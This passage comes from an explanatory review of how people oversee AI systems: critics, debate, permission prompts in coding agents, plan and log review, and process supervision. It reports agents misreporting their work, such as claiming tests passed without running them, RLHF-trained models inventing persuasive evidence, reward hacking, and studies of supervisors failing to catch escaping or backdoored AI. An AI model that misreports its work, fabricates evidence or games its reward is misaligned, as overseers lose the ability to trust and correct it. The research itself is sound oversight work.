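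When these critics were wrong, they had mostly approved a bad solution rather than invented a flaw in a good one. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, a system called Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers, and about 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented. Another system, CycleReviewer, invented 16.2% of the flaws it reported. All the invented flaws concerned minor points, so an author who had to choose could reasonably start with the serious objections.

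Some bad critiques are hard to recognise. In *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), models proposed columns for tables comparing research papers and then criticised their own proposals. One of the researchers read 25 of these critiques. Six were so generic that they had little to do with the table, and five looked right at first but turned out to be flawed. One of these five recommended merging two columns because they seemed to overlap.

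Missed errors are the bigger danger for someone who accepts work because a critic approved it. Suppose a quarter of a model's derivations contain an error, and a critic objects to 60% of those and to 10% of the sound ones. The chance of an error is 67% if the critic objects and still 13% if it doesn't. A student who checks only the derivations the critic objects to will accept 40% of the errors.

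### What debate has to beat

Most experiments compare debate with a consultant who is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this design because it gives the judge the same 50% chance of guessing correctly in both set-ups, and because it represents a worst case in which a model has learned to persuade people who can't tell whether it is right. Real models are usually right more often than that, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the usual finding amounts to saying that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

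*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed a harder test, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and argued that anyone studying debate should check that it improves on this simpler method. Kenton and colleagues made the comparison and found that judges in open consultancies were about equally convinced by the model's right and wrong choices. In debates, judges were much better at rejecting the model's wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same on most tasks, and higher with open consultancy on those with a hidden article. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers had similarly helped judges catch more errors without raising overall accuracy.

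Open consultancy has a flaw of its own as a baseline, since a judge who always agrees with a model that is usually right will score well. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

score difference = ln *p*(right) − ln *p*(wrong)

Here *p*(right) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the model argues for it, and *p*(wrong) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the model argues for that one. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so the difference between their natural logs is zero. If a consultant arguing alone can persuade the judge of the right answer with probability 0.8 and of the wrong answer with probability 0.6, the difference is 0.29. In a debate between identical models, the judge reads the same arguments whichever side a given copy takes,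 so a judge who gives the right answer with probability 0.8 must give the wrong one with probability 0.2, and the difference is 1.39.

Like d′, this measure does not reward a judge for agreeing with everything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used it in a test on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate did best. Consultancy did worse than giving the judge no help, and worse than having the judge read a single argument without being able to ask questions. The second comparison suggests that the conversation itself made this judge easier to mislead. The experiment was a small demonstration and used one fairly weak judge.

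### When the judge knows the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues raise a different objection, that the student might treat the opposing debater as a devil's advocate and discount its argument, however good it is. Ideally, the judge of a debate starts with no opinion and doesn't know which side the model favours, but the student has usually seen the model's answer before asking for a second opinion, or can guess it.

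Experiments with assigned sides can't detect this effect, because the judge doesn't know which answer the model would have given. Even the open debates that Kenton and colleagues analysed had assigned sides, and the researchers sorted them afterwards by the answer the model gave when asked directly. The judges in the critic experiment knew which solution they were evaluating, but they were AI models. Palod and colleagues came closer to testing the effect with two-sided explanations. People saw the model's answer along with the case for and against it, and they caught 53% of the errors. A stronger test would be to show people the same debate with and without a label marking which side is the model's own answer.

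### Judging stronger models

Debate is supposed to keep working when the models are far more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly supervision fails as that gap grows. They had AI models play four games, in each of which one side tries to get past a supervisor. The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess and convert a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

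chance that the supervisor wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₛ − *E*ᵥ)/400))

Here *E*ₛ is the supervised system's rating in the game and *E*ᵥ is the supervisor's. A supervisor rated 400 points lower in the game would win about 9% of the time. General ability affects performance in each game to a different degree, so the researchers fitted curves relating general ability to game ratings and used them to estimate success for a 400-point gap in general ability.

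| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These estimates assume that supervision can proceed in stages, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage must succeed, so if two stages each succeed 80% of the time, both succeed only 64% of the time. In all four games, the estimated success rate falls further as the supervised system gets stronger.

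Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks in the table, because a judge who guesses between two sides will be right about half the time. More encouragingly, on most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the backdoor game, by contrast, extra ability helped the attacker more than the supervisor. But general ability here means a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the response they prefer, and no people judged the debates.

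Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters oppose each other. Advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and two copies of one model could share a blind spot. If neither debater recognises that the swap in step four is invalid, the opponent will attack some other step, and the student may become more confident in step four because the debate left it unchallenged.

Khan and colleagues expect debate to work best when debaters can back up their claims with evidence the judge can trust. Without the verified quotes in their experiment, the debater with the wrong answer could have made up a version of the story that supported it. For the same reason, they suggest giving debaters in mathematics access to simulators. For the student, that evidence could be the numerical check of the original integral, which would count against the formula even if both debaters had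 defended the swap.

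## Approving an agent's plans and actions

An AI agent could do that numerical check for the student by writing and running a short program, then reporting the result. Depending on its settings, it might ask for approval before running anything, and the student would then be judging actions instead of lines of mathematics. A command can delete files or publish private data as soon as it runs, whereas a wrong line of mathematics does no harm until someone relies on it.

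### Permission prompts

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. A permission prompt pauses this loop after the proposal. The person can approve the command, reject it, or tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of a mistake that an approval prompt is supposed to stop. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Because the command looks ordinary, the user has to read it and compare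 it with what they wanted to catch the mistake.

Each approval takes only a few seconds, but a developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's usage data. After so many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's engineers call approval fatigue.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

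Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on approval fatigue with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.)

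The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the older research on complacency.

Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, a second model that decides whether to block an action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. The published overlap between the two is enough to fill in the whole table.

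| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring each command to pass both the check and a human tester would have stopped 943 commands, raising detection from 89.0% with the check alone to only 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their overall detection rate, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to catch.

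The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the check as without it. They might relax because something else is checking, or read more carefully because they see fewer prompts. Even if they caught 17% of the commands that the check missed, as they did of all commands early in a session, the combined catch rate would be only about 91%.

### How far the result carries over

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment to explain why it was replacing prompts with the automated check as the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic reports how many commands were caught and missed, but not what the commands were or how often testers rejected safe ones.

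The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing of their own at risk. A tester who approved a destructive command in a throwaway environment may have judged, correctly, that it could do no harm there. A developer whose own project is at risk would probably be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, so it is hard to say how far 13.6% is from the rate in real work.

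Part of the decline over a session may also reflect which testers answered the most prompts, rather than how tired they had become. Those who had already answered 50 may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

Users also have the least advantage over a check when a command is clearly dangerous. Whether deleting a branch is a mistake depends on what the user meant, which the user can judge better than any check. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the person wanted. Employees had refused some of these actions, and someone flagged the others later. The check missed 17% of the 52. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. Anthropic does not report how many of these actions an employee had caught. Still, people who know what they asked for could add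 more than six catches in a thousand if they read the prompt.

Anthropic wrote that the check was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that users review changes to such systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment if careful review means checking a few important decisions rather than answering dozens of prompts in a row.

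Data from real use support the experiment's result but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own setting, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

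### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but careful users would also have a high approval rate if almost all the proposed actions were safe.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 approval prompts are for dangerous commands. One user reads every prompt and rejects the 10 dangerous commands, along with 290 safe ones they would rather handle differently. Another user reads nothing and rejects 300 commands at random, which will usually include none of the dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%. When dangerous commands are this rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how people treat safe ones, which is why the experiment had to plant a dangerous command.

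Combining the two figures takes some guesswork. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts in general, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. That would mean they had some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones but needed strong evidence before rejecting any. It is unclear which of the two measures changed as sessions went on. A tired tester may stop reading commands, which lowers d′, or may notice that a command looks odd and approve it anyway, which raises c.

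Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue than their approval rate. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which lets almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether. People who do this have decided that the prompts are not worth answering, though they may still care about safety.

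### Rejecting a plan

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan contains more to object to than a single action does, so the higher rejection rate may not mean that people read plans more carefully. If users objected to each decision in a plan as rarely as they reject single actions, they would still object to at least one decision in 39% of plans with 16 independent decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶).

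A user may reject a plan without having found an error in it, because they prefer another library or have just thought of a better approach. A rejection rate doesn't separate these cases from rejections that catch errors. To tell them apart, researchers need plans that they know to be right or wrong.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people. An agent based on GPT-3.5 carried out six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card, in a simulated environment. Its initial plans were flawed for three tasks and good for the other three. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, oversee its execution one action at a time, do both or do neither. Those who oversaw execution could approve each action, give feedback or specify a different one.

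Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 127 people who could not edit the plan, and how often the task had the correct outcome.

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Correct with no involvement | Correct with editing and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
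| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans as often as the good ones (87% of each). He and colleagues suggest that this was because the flawed plans looked plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of what the task required. One participant left most of them alone because "they looked fine".

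Some of that trust was more reasonable than it appears. The researchers counted trust in any plan below their top rating as a mistake, yet the agent completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time with a plan they considered flawed. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced. The task required two transactions, buying euros and selling dollars, but the plan put both into one step. Because the agent turned each step into exactly one action, it always missed a transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, and the interface had a button for splitting a step, but only about 12% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions done.

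Editing corrected some bad plans but also damaged good ones. In the alarm task, the user wanted a 7:30 alarm every weekday, with Thursday's moved to eight in the evening. The agent got this right for 92% of people who had to accept the plan and 79% of those who could edit it. Across the six tasks, participants deleted steps more often than they added or split them. People who questioned a usually correct chatbot likewise lost some right answers while correcting wrong ones.

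### Watching each action

In a study by He and colleagues, overseeing the execution clearly helped with only one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could step in, the share of correct trips rose from about 5% to only 23%.

In the currency task, overseeing the execution without being able to edit the plan did not help. Participants could reject or change each action the agent proposed, but they could not add the transaction it had left out. Permission prompts have a similar gap, because no prompt appears for an action the agent leaves out.

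Involvement did not improve people's judgement of when to trust the result, but it lowered their confidence and raised their mental workload. In most of the experiments on questioning and research, by contrast, involvement made people more confident. One possible reason for the difference is that editing a plan with unfamiliar tools reminded participants of what they didn't know, while a fluent conversation made those gaps easier to overlook.

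The participants were crowd workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and the agent used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model by 2025. A newer agent would make fewer of these mistakes, but its flawed plans would probably be at least as plausible. More of its plans would also be good, so careless edits could ruin more good plans.

An agent may also depart from a plan after the person has read it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 2,646 real coding sessions in which an agent had stated a plan, and found that the agent abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code after it departed from the plan, so the departures were not a sign of bad work. But someone who approves a plan can't assume that the agent will follow it.

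### Reading the record afterwards

People often give an agent a task, do something else and come back when it has finished. They can then review its action log, which may run to dozens of steps with screenshots and commentary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such reviews, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web, runs code and records what it does.

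In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed this, although the basket contained two.

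The second study tested three ways of summarising the log of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People caught 9 of 23 wrong results with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the specification. The tasks varied between designs, so some of the difference may come from how hard the errors were to find.

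People who accepted a wrong result often said the process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows what kind of step the agent took but not whether the step succeeded. Searching the official website for a price is a sensible step even if the agent then reads the wrong line. How to display steps was also a question with chatbots' reasoning traces, but readers can compare an agent's log with screenshots of what happened.

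The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant lines and screenshots. Participants judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary one, and half of the results were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48.

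| Interface | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 3.64 | 5.05 |
| New interface | 13 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 4.82 | 4.71 |

The new interface did not help people catch more errors. Accuracy rose only because people no longer rejected two correct results. People who caught an error took about 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who missed one were much more confident than before.

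The last two columns suggest another drawback of the new interface. With the ordinary log, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt gave some warning of errors. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. The ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface ticked it.

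These results are tentative because the study had only 12 participants. The estimated rise in confidence about missed errors is large, but its 95% interval starts just above zero. Participants could also browse the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. In everyday use, few people would spend four minutes checking a result.

Many people would read only the agent's closing message, which gives them even less to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the recorded actions in 5,115 coding sessions. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. But the messages were only slightly less complete in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code than in those where they didn't,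 so an incomplete message is only a weak sign that the code will need changes. When an agent had departed from its plan, the sequence of actions in its message tended to resemble the plan more than what it had actually done.

Some messages also contained claims that the log did not support. According to one, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. A user who relied on that message would have approved untested code, but anyone who checked the log could have seen the problem.

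### Silent defects

Even when the tests run and pass, the code may contain a silent defect, an error that gives no outward sign of failure. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Because they found agent-written code hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

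Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what happens when that guarantee fails. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

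Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. Advanced programmers fixed 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up a club member's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. To catch the error, a person has to think that refunds might be handled wrongly, test them and notice that the total is not zero. The researchers traced how far people got in each case.

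| How far the person got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few people skipped checking altogether. The largest group of failures, 23 of 43, came from people who checked, but never looked at anything specific to the task. Some asked the agent to check its own code or to handle edge cases, which leaves the agent to identify what might be wrong. If it missed refunds when it wrote the code, it may miss them again when it writes the tests.

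The number of checks was therefore a poor guide to their quality, and so was how active people were. People who fixed a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, and they spent more of that time not typing. They may have been reading the code or thinking about the requirements, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

People were about equally confident whether or not they had fixed the defect. How thoroughly they thought they had checked was a better sign, at least compared with their own usual standard. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, out of five, on the task where they succeeded. Someone deciding whether to hand in a piece of code might do better to ask whether they checked it as well as the last one than whether they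 feel sure.

### Feedback and visible failures

Participants in this experiment learned how well their first three solutions had done before they started the other three. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, though their confidence hardly changed. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second half, but more of their checks dealt with the task's requirements, and they were better at recognising a defect when they had the evidence.

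This result is more hopeful than most, and it agrees with the evidence that people work better with AI when they learn the correct answers. But everyone received the feedback, so practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement. The feedback also told participants that the study contained hidden defects, a clear hint that developers seldom get at work. One participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions".

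An obvious failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That one success may have restored their trust. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with the share of silent defects fixed ranging from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

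The tasks were short, and because the researchers planted the defects, a current agent might not make these particular mistakes. A real project would also have more tests, but it would have far more code, and the person would have to think of the refunds among hundreds of other possibilities.

### Fewer bad actions or better corrections

So far the measure of success has been how many errors people catch. Supervision can also prevent errors, and the detection rate does not count the errors it prevents. Suppose an agent takes 40 harmful actions under one form of supervision and 20 under another, and people stop half of them in each case. The detection rate is 50% both times, but the second form lets through 10 harmful actions instead of 20.

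In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person was involved. The strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to than whether they managed to correct them. Agents took fewer such actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred.

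This result is more favorable to plan review than the experiment with GPT-3.5 was. Both results can be true, because a plan can steer a capable agent away from trouble even if the person doesn't spot any error in it. For example, someone who reads that the agent will look for the cheapest ticket may add that it must not enter any payment details. That instruction rules out a class of harmful actions without correcting anything in the plan.

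According to Chen and colleagues, people overseeing a running agent needed both the controls and the ability to recognise when a risky moment required their judgement. Permission prompts make this difficult because they use the same kind of dialogue for a deletion as for a harmless search. A system that asked only about actions that are hard to undo would give people fewer decisions to make and more reason to take each one seriously. But it would rely on the software to identify those actions, and users would not be asked about any it missed.

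### What experienced users do

Developers who use agents a great deal seem to move away from approving every action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a study of Claude Code sessions that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with roughly 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work that the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

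Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. If that is right, experienced users are still supervising, but they make fewer decisions and make them when something catches their attention.

The figures don't show whether experienced users catch more errors by interrupting the agent than by approving each action. A user who approves by hand can object by rejecting a prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption, so some of the rise in interruptions may be objections that users would otherwise have made by rejecting prompts. A turn without prompts may also contain more actions, which gives users more occasions to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed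 from other users from the start.

Nobody planted errors in these sessions, so how many errors users missed is unknown. Interrupting works only if the problem is visible while the agent is running. A developer watching the commands may see a deletion in time to stop it, but the code that ignored refunds ran without error messages and passed its checks.

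## Training models on human ratings of their steps

If a company trains a coding agent on people's approvals, a program that ignores refunds but passes its checks earns the same reward as a correct one. A rater who misses the defect in training data may lead the model to write many more faulty programs, whereas a developer who misses it in their own project ends up with one.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. Having people rate every output during training would be too slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

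In process supervision, people label each step of a solution as right or wrong, and a reward model learns to predict those labels. Developers can use the reward model to train the main model or to pick the best of many finished solutions. Outcome supervision labels only the final result. If a student's formula is wrong because of a mistake in step four, outcome supervision marks the formula wrong without identifying the step. When the answer is known, a program can supply outcome labels with almost no human effort, but step labels need someone who can judge the steps.

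### What step labels achieved in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind compared feedback on a model's steps with feedback on its final answers, using school maths problems. Annotators saw a reference solution beside the model's and marked the model's first major mistake. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer had at least one faulty step.

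| How the researchers trained the model | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model that learned from human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then a reward model that learned from final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two methods gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the model that learned only from final answers made more faulty steps when it reached right answers. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model had to work out how many he uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still gave the correct answer, 12.

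The last row was a surprise because that reward model was trained without human step labels. Yet its predictions agreed with the human labels on 85% of steps, and with the final-answer labels it was trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps more often lead to results that people rate highly.

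Raters disagreed about what counts as a faulty step, even in school maths. For one model that the researchers had rewarded for final answers, the average estimate of the error rate was 12.4%. It would have been 2.1% if both raters had to agree that a step was wrong, and 22.8% if one was enough.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used far more labels and harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions by a version of GPT-4. The labellers knew the correct final answer and usually stopped at the first wrong step. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, so each contained a mistake the model had failed to detect.

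When the finished reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels again produced better results.

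Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose between solutions and did not train the main model on its scores. Their results therefore don't show what a model learns when it is rewarded for scoring well with such a reward model. The reward model did have weaknesses that this training could exploit. For example, it accepted a mistaken solution to a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution gave 1/6, counting one successful exchange for each colour out of 30 possible exchanges. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved, and returning either one works, so the answer is 1/3.

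### Who labels the steps now

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes step labels as the gold standard, but expensive because an expert has to evaluate every step or a formal verifier has to check every inference. This expense leads developers to look for substitutes for human labels.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes one substitute for human ratings, in which a model finishes the solution eight times from a given step. The step's label depends on how often those attempts reach the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a reward model that evaluates each step and the whole solution, although its training rewards only the evaluation of the whole. A developer can therefore use a "process reward model" even if nobody has read any of the steps.

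These labels don't depend on what a human rater notices, but they can still miss errors. If the invalid swap in step four gives the right value for this integrand, attempts that continue from it will often reach the right answer, and the step will get a good label. The methods also need problems with known answers. Elasky and colleagues report that developers still rely heavily on ratings by human experts, language models or both in areas such as creative writing and experiment design, where programs can't easily check the result.

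### How a blind spot becomes a training target

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of invented references. The people whose preferences train the model can tell invented references from real ones only by looking them up, and they generally don't.

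The same thing can happen with a single step. Suppose a model sometimes has to justify swapping two integrals, and it writes either a smooth sentence that is wrong or an awkward argument that is correct. Raters approve the wrong version 80% of the time and the correct one 60% of the time, because it is hard to follow. At first the model writes the wrong version 20% of the time. In each round of training, the developers keep the steps that raters approved and train the model to write the two versions in the same proportions as in those steps. The odds of the wrong version then grow by a factor of 0.80/0.60, or 4/3, per round.

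| Rounds of training | Model writes the wrong version | Raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 64% |
| 1 | 25% | 65% |
| 5 | 51% | 70% |
| 10 | 82% | 76% |

A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the model was improving. This happens whenever raters approve this kind of wrong step more often than the right one, even if they are careful and don't favor the model.

Training can also lower the share of errors that raters catch, even if their skill stays the same. Suppose a model makes 50 sign errors, of which raters catch 90%, and 50 invalid swaps, of which they catch 20%. Overall, they catch 55%. If training then removes 45 of the sign errors and none of the swaps, the model makes 55 errors instead of 100, but raters catch only 26% of them because most are now invalid swaps.

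Uesato and colleagues recommend process supervision where no reliable measure of the outcome exists, partly because a model gains nothing from manipulating people's later opinions if people judge each action separately. But they point out that the raters have to understand the task. Raters often have the most trouble judging steps in tasks without a reliable measure of success, so process supervision may work least well on the tasks they recommend it for.

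### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to spot. People judged the outputs of small models, with about seven billion parameters, from before and after this training.

In the first task, a model answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the story but had only three minutes. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

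For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

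| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, although the models were hardly more accurate than before. With the first reward, evaluators ended up misjudging more than half the answers. Since roughly half the answers were right, greater leniency alone can't explain that, so the evaluators had also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

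The evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

The evaluators' comments suggest that training made the model's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other. In one case, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed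 the evaluator's first test.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the evaluators judged whole outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether rating each step would have made the errors easier or harder to find.

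### Problems with the experiment

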